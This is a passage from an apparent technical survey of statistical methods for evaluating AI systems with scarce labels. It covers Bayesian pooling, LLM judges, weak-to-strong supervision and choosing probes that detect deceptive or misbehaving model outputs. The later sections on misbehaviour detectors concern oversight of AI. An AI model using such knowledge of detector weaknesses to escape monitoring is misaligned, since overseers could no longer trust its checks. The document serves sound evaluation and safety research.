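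The UK AI Security Institute has published software for such models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. The models can have several levels, such as repeated attempts within questions, questions within topics, and topics within domains.

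How far the scores move depends on how much we assume the topics differ. Suppose a system answers ten questions on each of five topics and gets 10, 8, 7, 6 and 4 right, for an average of 70%. The table shows the estimates for the best and worst topics. The two middle rows use Beta priors centred on 70%.

| Assumption about the topics | Estimate for 10 out of 10 | Estimate for 4 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
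| Unrelated, each with a uniform prior | 92% | 42% |
| True accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 19 points | 90% | 50% |
| True accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 10 points | 80% | 60% |
| All equally hard | 70% | 70% |

The fifty answers hardly distinguish between the last three rows. They are only 1.2 times as probable under a spread of 19 points as under a spread of 10, and 2.3 times as probable as under no spread. A full hierarchical model averages over the possible spreads, but with five topics its estimates depend largely on the prior for the spread, so it helps to report them under two or three priors.

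Pooling can also change the ranking when topics or systems have different numbers of questions. With the 10-point spread, three right answers out of three give an estimate of 74%, while 18 out of 20 give 80%.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related answers. In a test of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. This stability is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior would also make them stable.

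A Bayesian model also gives the probability that a system has passed a threshold. If the threshold is 80% and the system gets 17 of 20 questions right, a uniform prior gives only a 63% chance that its true accuracy is above 80%. Small samples call for care in applying Luettgau and colleagues' advice that fully overlapping intervals support concluding that two systems are equivalent. Two systems that each get 7 of 10 questions right have identical intervals, but there is roughly a 60% chance that their true accuracies differ by more than 10 points.

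### A few long tasks

Tests of AI agents often include many short tasks and very few long ones, since long tasks are expensive to write and run. The evaluation group METR summarises a system's results on such tests by its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. The usual way to estimate the time horizon is to fit a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length.

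Suppose a system completes 18 of 20 one-hour tasks and three of four eight-hour tasks. The odds of success are 9 to 1 at one hour and 3 to 1 at eight, so they fall by a factor of 3 over three doublings of length. If the trend continues, the odds become even after another three doublings, so the estimated horizon is 64 hours. If the system had completed only two of the four long tasks, the estimate would be 8 hours. If it had completed all four, the fitted curve would rise with length and there would be no horizon.

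A hierarchical model can steady the estimate by using other systems' results to set the slope of the curve. Suppose their odds of success typically halve with each doubling of task length. With that slope fixed, the estimate is about 13 hours if the system completes three of the long tasks and 9 hours if it completes two, so one task no longer changes the result by a factor of eight. But the drop from 64 hours to 13 comes entirely from the assumed slope. If the new system really does hold up better on long tasks, 13 hours is far too low, and only testing it on more long tasks could show whether it does.

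Sparse data can also leave a quantity undetermined, however many observations are collected. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) estimates users' satisfaction from the few who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 30 clicks of each kind. These counts fit a satisfaction rate of 50% if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click, but they also fit a rate of 80% if dissatisfied users are four times as likely to click.

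In simulations that treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, estimates using informed priors on how often people click were off by 4 to 13 points, while those using weak priors were off by 22 to 33. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest getting the necessary figures from the feedback channel itself, but as the example shows, you can't tell how likely each group is to click from click counts alone. Checking a few dozen randomly chosen conversations would work better.

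### Choosing which questions to label

Running several systems on unlabelled questions is often much cheaper than having experts write the correct answers. As with reward models, questions on which the systems agree say nothing about which is better. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, turned this idea into a procedure called Select-LLM, which can handle any number of systems:

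1. Give each candidate $j$ the same weight $p_j$, which represents the probability that it is the best.
2. Have every candidate answer every question, and measure the similarity $s$ between each pair of answers.
3. Ask a person to label the question $q$ with the lowest value of $\sum_j\sum_k p_jp_k\,s(f_j(q),f_k(q))$, where $f_j(q)$ is candidate $j$'s answer.
4. Raise the weights of candidates whose answers resemble the correct one, and return to the third step until the labels run out.

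The sum is low when the candidates most likely to be best give different answers to a question, so the method selects questions that can distinguish between those candidates.

Durmazkeser and colleagues tested the procedure on 23 data sets with recorded answers from 156 models. To identify the best model, it needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest of five rival strategies. But on six data sets, a simpler rule that picks questions with little agreement did better for up to the first 16% of the question pool. The pools held 200 to 1,000 questions, so 16% is 32 to 160 labels, and someone with forty labels might never get past this early phase.

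How far a wrong choice falls short of the best model also matters. Durmazkeser and colleagues measured this gap for each strategy's bad runs, using the 95th percentile, at the point where Select-LLM found the best model 70% of the time. Select-LLM had the smallest gap, or tied for it, on only ten of the 23 data sets. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, its gap was 14.4%, compared with 2.4% for randomly chosen questions. With few labels, it is probably safer to choose some of the questions at random.

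Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM to pick?*, adapted the approach to questions that arrive one at a time. Their method decides at random whether to request each label, with a higher probability when the candidates' answers differ and it is still unclear which candidate is best. It then divides the loss by that probability, so a question with a 20% chance of being labelled counts five times if it is labelled. This corrects for uneven sampling, but with thirty labels a single heavily weighted answer could decide the comparison. Across ten data sets and more than 130 models, the method needed up to 72% fewer labels than competing methods.

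### Correcting an AI judge

Another way to save labels is to let a language model mark the answers. The judge makes mistakes, so people also mark a small sample. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q_1$ of the right answers and rejects a share $q_0$ of the wrong ones. If the system's true accuracy is $\theta$, the share of answers the judge accepts is

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

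$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

With $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.7$, the judge passes 60% of the answers from a system that is 50% accurate, and 78% of the answers from one that is 80% accurate. A 30-point difference in accuracy therefore becomes an 18-point difference in pass rate.

The correction removes the bias, but errors in the estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$ add noise. Suppose people mark 40 answers, half of which are correct, and the judge marks an unlimited number. The corrected accuracy has a standard error of 10.2 points. Using the 40 human labels alone would give a standard error of 7.9 points.

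Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score is more precise than human labels alone. A judge that recognises right and wrong answers equally well has to be correct more than 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where the system's accuracy is 50%. If it is correct 90% of the time, it helps only for systems with accuracies between 17% and 83%. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of seven judges was good enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 were closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

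Human labels are more useful when they also estimate the accuracy directly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analysed a form of prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human score and adjusts it for luck in the sample. With many judged answers, the estimate is

$$\bar s+\lambda\,(\bar j_{\text{all}}-\bar j_{\text{labelled}}),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average human mark and the two $\bar j$ terms are the judge's average marks on all answers and on the human-labelled ones. If the judge passes 70% of the labelled answers but only 60% of all answers, the labelled ones were probably easier than usual, and the estimate goes down.

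With the best $\lambda$, which is 0.625 in the earlier example, the standard error falls to 6.3 points. The same judge made the estimate worse under the other formula, but here 40 labels plus the judge give an estimate as precise as 64 labels alone would. In practice, $\lambda$ also has to be estimated from the labels, which makes the result somewhat less precise.

The choice between the formulas also depends on where the human labels came from. Suppose people marked answers from an older system with 50% accuracy, and the new system has 80%. The basic prediction-powered estimate, with $\lambda=1$, applies the judge's average error on the old system to the new one and gives 68%. The formula from Lee and colleagues gives the correct 80% if $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the same for both systems. They may well differ, because a better system's mistakes can be harder to spot. If the judge rejects only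 half of the new system's wrong answers instead of 70%, the formula gives 87%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an extension that lets the judge's error rates differ between groups of answers, though forty labels are too few to estimate many separate rates.

One can also choose which items people label to check a judge. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws twenty random sets of items and picks the one on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full collection. People then label that set. This cut the number of labels needed to estimate the judge's agreement with people by about a third.

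### Why a judge rarely saves more than half the labels

When a judge model has marked many answers, prediction-powered inference makes each human label as informative as $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge is no better at the task than the system it marks. Such a judge can at most double the value of the human labels, regardless of how many answers it marks or which unbiased correction is used. For example, if the judge and the system are each 90% accurate on yes/no questions and make independent errors, forty human labels become as informative as 66. In their experiments, judges rarely more than doubled the value of the labels, and did so only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones.

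Without a correction, a judge can rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly and marks other systems against its own answers. Systems A and B both get those questions right, and A also gets another 5% of all questions right, while B gets another 10%. B is therefore more accurate, at 90% to A's 85%. But A agrees with the judge on 95% of questions and B on only 90%, so B gets the lower score.

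The limit matters most for the newest systems, because there may be no judge better than the systems themselves. Human labels can't be replaced in that case, although doubling a set of forty labels is still useful.

### Keeping weak judges

Many evaluations use a panel of judges and discard the least accurate. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues that this is usually a mistake when the aim is a reliable probability. Its method gives each judge a weight equal to the logarithm of (right verdicts + 1)/(wrong verdicts + 1) on human-labelled pairs of answers. A judge with 18 of 20 right gets a weight of 1.85, one with ten right gets zero, and one with five right gets −0.98, so its votes count in reverse. A final step, calibration, adjusts the combined probabilities to match how often the combined verdicts are correct.

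On four benchmarks with panels of 38 to 174 judges, the calibrated full panel had lower log loss than the three or five most accurate judges. On RewardBench 2, its log loss was 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the top five. The full panel still did better with as few as 20 labels. The ten best judges did slightly better than the full panel on one benchmark, LLMBar, where two of the remaining judges did worse than chance.

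Calibration is essential here because judges often make the same mistakes, so adding up their votes as if they were independent produces extreme probabilities. On JudgeBench, the full panel's log loss before calibration was 1.22, worse than the 0.69 a coin flip would score, while the top three scored 0.50. The top three were also more accurate, 80% compared with 74%. Someone who only needs a verdict on each pair may still do better with a few good judges.

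The calibrated losses are surprisingly low and need some caution. Each wrong verdict has a loss of at least 0.69, so with an average loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench, at most 2.3% of verdicts can be wrong, compared with 26% before calibration. Adjusting a single combined score would rarely improve accuracy that much. It could if, for example, the correct answer nearly always had the same label in the data, because the calibration step could then predict that label without using the judges' scores. Keeping weak judges is sound in principle, since an ideal predictor can't do worse with more information, but these results are weaker evidence for it than they first appear.

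### When the winner needs fresh labels

Someone who only has to pick a system, and will use the winner whatever its accuracy, can use every label for the comparison. Reporting how good the winner is or checking it against a threshold requires fresh labels, because the comparison distorts the winner's score.

One cause is selection optimism, the amount by which the winner's score overstates its true accuracy on average. With forty shared questions and a correlation of one half between errors, it is about 7 points for ten systems that are all 80% accurate, but only about 2.5 points for two. A hierarchical model would pull the winner's score back towards 80%, and Luettgau and colleagues say that such models need no separate correction for multiple comparisons. That is reasonable if the assumed spread between systems is about right, but forty questions are too few to establish that.

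Labelling questions because the candidates disagree on them causes a different problem. As with reward models, these labels provide little information about overall accuracy. The online method's weights don't fully solve this, because the method never requests a label when all the candidates give the same answer, and that answer may be wrong.

An AI judge's verdict on the winning system should be checked against new human labels if the existing labels are for other systems' answers or were used to choose the judge. The new labels should cover a random sample of the winner's answers. Even if 18 of 20 sampled answers are right, the 95% credible interval for the winner's accuracy runs from 70% to 97%, assuming a uniform prior.

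## Choosing supervisors and detectors when trusted labels are scarce

Checking a random sample of answers works only if someone can tell which answers are right. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which people could not reliably judge to be safe or dangerous. Experts' time is also limited, and *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that even the best experts know only a narrow field. There may be nobody who can confirm an answer that spans several fields.

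Real misbehaviour is rare as well. If one output in a thousand is deceptive, labelling 100 random outputs finds a deceptive one less than 10% of the time, and finding three takes 3,000 labels on average. Developers therefore use substitutes, such as labels from weaker models or staged misbehaviour. These may differ systematically from the cases that matter. Cross-validation, description length and marginal likelihood all score candidates on the labels at hand, so none can correct for such a difference.

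### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used a small model as a stand-in for a person supervising a more capable AI system. They fine-tuned the small model, called the weak supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the strong student, on those weak labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

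$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

If the supervisor has 60% accuracy, the student 75%, and the same large model 90% after training on correct labels, PGR is 50%. A student that copies its supervisor exactly has a PGR of zero.

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles and the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On the language tasks, PGR was often above 50% for the largest students, but for reward models it was usually about 10%.

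An extra training term, the confidence loss, reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The loss relies on knowing how common each answer is, and these tasks had equal numbers of both answers. For rare misbehaviour, someone would have to estimate how common it is from the weak labels.

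### What correct labels added

Strong students often improved early in training and then got worse as they learned their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues used correct test labels to find the best point to stop training, and measured how much stopping there helped. They call this cheating, because nobody would have those labels in the situation they were imitating.

| Task | Alternative to stopping on correct labels | Gain in PGR from correct labels |
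|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Train to the end | about 5 points |
| Language tasks | Train to the end | 15 points |
| Language tasks | Stop on weak labels | 10 points |
| Language tasks, supervisor much weaker than student | Stop on weak labels | 15 points |
| The same, with the confidence loss | Stop on weak labels | about 5 points |

For the main results, the researchers used weak labels to decide when to stop training on the language tasks, and trained to the end for chess and reward models. But their most encouraging reward-model result, a PGR of 30–40%, used correct labels to decide when to stop, together with extra training on the text of the answers. Correct labels also influenced the results indirectly, because the researchers checked their methods against them many times during development and tuned settings on eight of the language tasks with smaller models. They kept GPT-4 out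 of this process, which makes the GPT-4 results more convincing.

A few dozen trusted labels could not have replaced the full test set for deciding when to stop training. In the example with accuracies of 60% and 90%, 10 points of PGR equal 3 points of accuracy. If two versions of the student disagree on 10% of inputs, detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy with 80% power takes about 860 labels. With only 40 labels, picking the version that scores higher, and flipping a coin for ties, selects the better one about 72% of the time.

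The chess data also provided a test of distribution shift, a difference between the examples used for training or selection and those the model is later used on. Models fine-tuned on correct solutions to easy puzzles did well on the whole test set, but on hard puzzles they did about the same as, or slightly worse than, models without fine-tuning. A validation set of easy puzzles would not have revealed this. Burns and colleagues also warn that their set-up may make human supervision look more effective than it will be. Human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than small models' errors were for these students, and the pre-training text already contained human-level answers to many of the tasks.

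### Selecting on weak labels

Collecting more weak labels doesn't remove their bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, within its framework, training on weak labels does not in general lead to the right answer, even with unlimited data. Selecting models by their agreement with weak labels can also favour the wrong one, just as an uncorrected AI judge can rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose the weak labels for a yes/no task are 80% accurate. Student A copies them perfectly, so it is also 80% accurate. Student B is 90% accurate, and its errors are independent of the weak labels' errors. A agrees with the weak labels 100% of the time and B only 74%, so selecting on weak labels favours the worse student, however many labels there are. Selecting on twenty trusted labels would pick B 81% of the time.

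In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested how much methods for training on weak labels depend on trusted labels. They compared five such methods on eight English-language datasets, with tasks such as classifying reviews and finding names in text. The weak labels often came from simple rules, such as keyword searches. They chose each method's settings and stopping time using trusted validation labels, using weak validation labels, or at random.

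Every method did better than the weak labels when its settings were chosen using trusted validation labels. With weak validation labels, the methods hardly improved on the weak labels and did no better than with random settings. A small trusted set was enough for selection, since the gains usually levelled off at around 30 examples per class.

However, those examples were often more useful for training than for validation. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model directly on them, with fixed settings and no validation set, it usually matched or beat COSINE, one of the best weak-label methods, at 10 to 20 examples per class. With fewer than five per class, COSINE did better. On name-finding tasks, the fine-tuned model needed 50 to 400 trusted sentences to match COSINE, depending on the dataset.

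When models were trained on the weak labels first and then on the trusted ones, plain fine-tuning in the first step matched or beat the more elaborate methods. With 50 trusted examples per class, though, the weak labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. Burns and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned the student on weak labels and used correct labels only to train a linear classifier on its internal activations. The classifier's average accuracy was 78%, compared with 72% without the earlier fine-tuning and 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels.

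In the second step, trusted labels helped most when about half of them contradicted the weak ones. A random sample contains fewer contradictions. If the weak labels are 80% accurate, for example, they are wrong on only four of twenty examples. As with reward models, labelling mainly the cases where the sources disagree, plus a few random ones, would probably find more contradictions.

A reply, *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), argues that weak labels looked so unhelpful because the benchmark tasks were too simple. It proposes testing on tasks with many classes, very unequal class sizes or specialist content. Misbehaviour detection usually has the last two properties, so the crossover at around ten examples per class may not apply to it.

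### Which supervisor to learn from

Someone with several sources of weak labels might naturally pick the most accurate one. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why this can be a mistake. Their theory covers squared error and students that learn linearly, such as a single linear layer on top of a frozen network. Let $e$ be a supervisor's error, and split it into $Pe$, the part the student can represent, and $Qe$, the part it can't. When the student learns by least squares from plenty of weakly labelled examples,

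$$\text{supervisor's error}=\|Pe\|^2+\|Qe\|^2,\qquad \text{student's error}=A+\|Pe\|^2.$$

Here $A$ is the error that would remain even with perfect labels. The student learns $Pe$ along with the task and filters out $Qe$. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 4, all of it in $Pe$, and another has an error of 9, with only 1 in $Pe$. The second is better for training even though it is less accurate. For a weighted mixture of supervisors, $e$ is the weighted average of their errors, so errors that cancel between supervisors do no harm.

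We can't tell from unlabelled data which supervisor is better in this sense. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that fit the same inputs, the same supervisors' answers and the same trained students. Under one, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error of 4.25, higher than the supervisor's 3.25. Under the other, the same student has an error of 8.25, lower than the supervisor's 11.25. The best mixture of the two supervisors also changes, from 5/8 of the first and 3/8 of the second to the reverse.

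The practical remedy is to train a student on each supervisor's labels and use the trusted labels to compare the students rather than the supervisors. This requires more computation but no extra labels. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ trusted labels coded as −1 and 1, Li and Cai's bound on the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is $(m-1)/n$. For four supervisors and 30 labels, the bound is 0.1, on a scale where always predicting 0 has an error of 1. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features in the student's representation.

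That guarantee is an average over the inputs from which the trusted labels came, so it can hide failures on rare inputs. If a type of case makes up 1% of inputs, there is a 74% chance that 30 randomly chosen labelled examples include none of that type. The paper proves that this risk can dominate the comparison when the possible error on such cases is large enough.

The evidence is entirely synthetic. In an ensemble built to have structured errors, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure. Li and Cai leave open how often real supervisors have structured errors like these, and the theory doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network.

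### Detectors that all have perfect scores

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, for example to detect deception. Probes are quick to train, so someone can try dozens on a handful of examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared standard probes with ones based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which translate activations into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Researchers hoped that features resembling human concepts would help most when examples were few.

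The comparison used 113 yes/no tasks and training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. For each task and size, the researchers chose the probe with the highest validation ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. They chose once from five standard methods and once from those methods plus SAE probes, then compared the two chosen probes on test data. With 4 to 12 examples, they validated by leaving out two at a time. With two or three, they chose settings by the score on the training examples.

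With few examples, most methods had a perfect validation AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes. This rule is why SAE probes won most of the comparisons at small training sizes, so their win count is misleading. On the test data, adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any training size.

Perfect scores are common because AUC depends only on the ranking. With three positive and three negative examples, a useless probe ranks every positive above every negative 5% of the time, and at least one of ten independent useless probes does so 40% of the time. If scores are normally distributed, a probe with a true AUC of 0.8 gets a perfect score 32% of the time, and one with 0.9 does so 55% of the time. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that a probe is the better one. In the study, there were also ten settings to choose from for each method,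 which made perfect scores even more likely.

As with prompts, log loss would break most of these ties. Suppose two ready-made probes score three cases of misbehaviour and three harmless outputs. Probe A gives each case of misbehaviour a probability of 60% and each harmless output 40%, while B gives 90% and 10%. Both have a perfect AUC, but the total log loss is 3.06 for A and 0.63 for B, so the six labels are 11 times as probable under B as under A. However, log loss can favour the less accurate candidate. If B had given one of the three cases of misbehaviour only 10%, its total would be 2.83, still better than A's, even though B missed a case that A ranked correctly.

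A prior like the earlier one for prompts would make the choice more cautious. If A is a plain logistic regression with half the prior weight and B is one of ten alternatives that share the other half equally, B's advantage has to exceed a factor of ten. It barely exceeds ten with all six right, and falls well short with the miss. A simpler rule is to name a default probe in advance and keep it unless another probe has a higher AUC, so ties go to the default. Logistic regression is a reasonable default because it was most often the best standard method when the study had plenty of data.

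### Staged and real misbehaviour

None of these rules helps if the examples are unlike the cases the detector will meet. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes to recognise the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested them on French translations. The best single SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. Another feature, which seemed to respond to laboratory equipment, went from 0.73 to 0.65. The first feature was far better on English validation data, but the two performed about equally in French. Because validation scores can't be trusted under such a shift, the researchers compared one standard probe with one SAE probe chosen beforehand for these tests. The standard probe generally did better.

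A dataset can also contain accidental clues. In one of the study's tasks, distinguishing human text from ChatGPT's, the AI text more often ended in a full stop and the human text in a space. A feature that responded mainly to punctuation had an AUC of 0.82. Cross-validation would not have revealed this problem, because the same clue was present in every fold. Similarly, if researchers write all the examples of misbehaviour themselves, a probe may learn to recognise their style.

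A few real cases can be more useful for choosing a detector than many staged ones. Suppose detector X catches 95% of staged misbehaviour but only 40% of real misbehaviour, while Y catches 85% and 80%, and both raise equally few false alarms. A choice based on a thousand staged cases would almost certainly favour X. A choice based on three real cases would favour Y 84% of the time, if the detectors' errors are independent and ties are settled by a coin flip. If the three real cases were pooled with 97 staged ones, X would still be expected to catch more, 93% against 85%, so it is better to score real cases separately. Three cases are still far too few to estimate how well the chosen detector works. With a uniform prior, catching all three gives a 95% interval for the detection rate of 40% to 99%.

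### Experts who can only rule answers out

A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. Yin and colleagues use such judgements to estimate a system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with $K$ options. For each question, they pick one option at random and ask the expert responsible for that option whether it is correct. A "yes" reveals the answer, and a "no" rules out one option.

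If the system's answer is right, it never matches the ruled-out option. If it is wrong, it matches with probability $1/(K-1)$, because each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. With true accuracy $A$, the share of ruled-out options that the system avoids is therefore

$$q=A+(1-A)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}.$$

Solving for $A$ and putting in the observed share $\hat q$ gives the estimate, which is right on average:

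$$\hat A=(K-1)\,\hat q-(K-2).$$

With four options, a system that avoids 90% of the ruled-out answers has an estimated accuracy of $3\times0.9-2=70\%$. For $n$ ruled-out answers, the variance is

$$\frac{(A+K-2)(1-A)}{n},$$

compared with $A(1-A)/n$ for full labels. Matching the precision of full labels takes $1+(K-2)/A$ times as many, which is 3.5 times for a system with 80% accuracy on four-option questions. For 16 options and 20% accuracy, it is 71 times.

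The full and partial labels can be combined. Forty expert judgements on four-option questions give ten full answers and 30 ruled-out ones on average. At 80% accuracy, weighting the two estimates by the inverse of their variances gives a standard error of 9.3 points, about the same as 19 full labels would. This weighting can fail in small samples. If the system gets all ten fully labelled questions right, which happens 11% of the time, the estimated variance for those ten is zero and the other 30 get no weight. Yin and colleagues' maximum-likelihood version avoids this problem by fitting one accuracy to both kinds of label.

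They simulated the experts' judgements from known answers. On medical abstracts, full labels gave an accuracy of 70.4%, ruled-out answers 68.8% and the weighted combination 69.7%. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries, the standard error was about 16 points with ruled-out answers alone and 7 with full labels, although there were 15 times as many ruled-out answers as full labels.

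Ruled-out answers can also help choose between systems. The correction doesn't change the ranking when all systems answer the same questions, but a 10-point difference in accuracy on four-option questions shrinks to 3.3 points in the share of ruled-out answers avoided, so distinguishing similar systems would take many more than a few dozen judgements.

The formula depends on choosing the expert at random. If a hospital asks the specialist whose field seems closest, the ruled-out options will be the plausible ones. If those options match half of the system's wrong answers instead of a third, a system with 80% accuracy would avoid only 90% of the ruled-out options, and its estimated accuracy would be 70%. If experts instead rule out options that no system would choose, every system's estimate will be 100%. Random assignment prevents both errors, but it can't make the questions representative.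 If the hospital leaves out patients whose diagnosis nobody ever confirmed, the estimate will not cover the cases in which doctors most need help.
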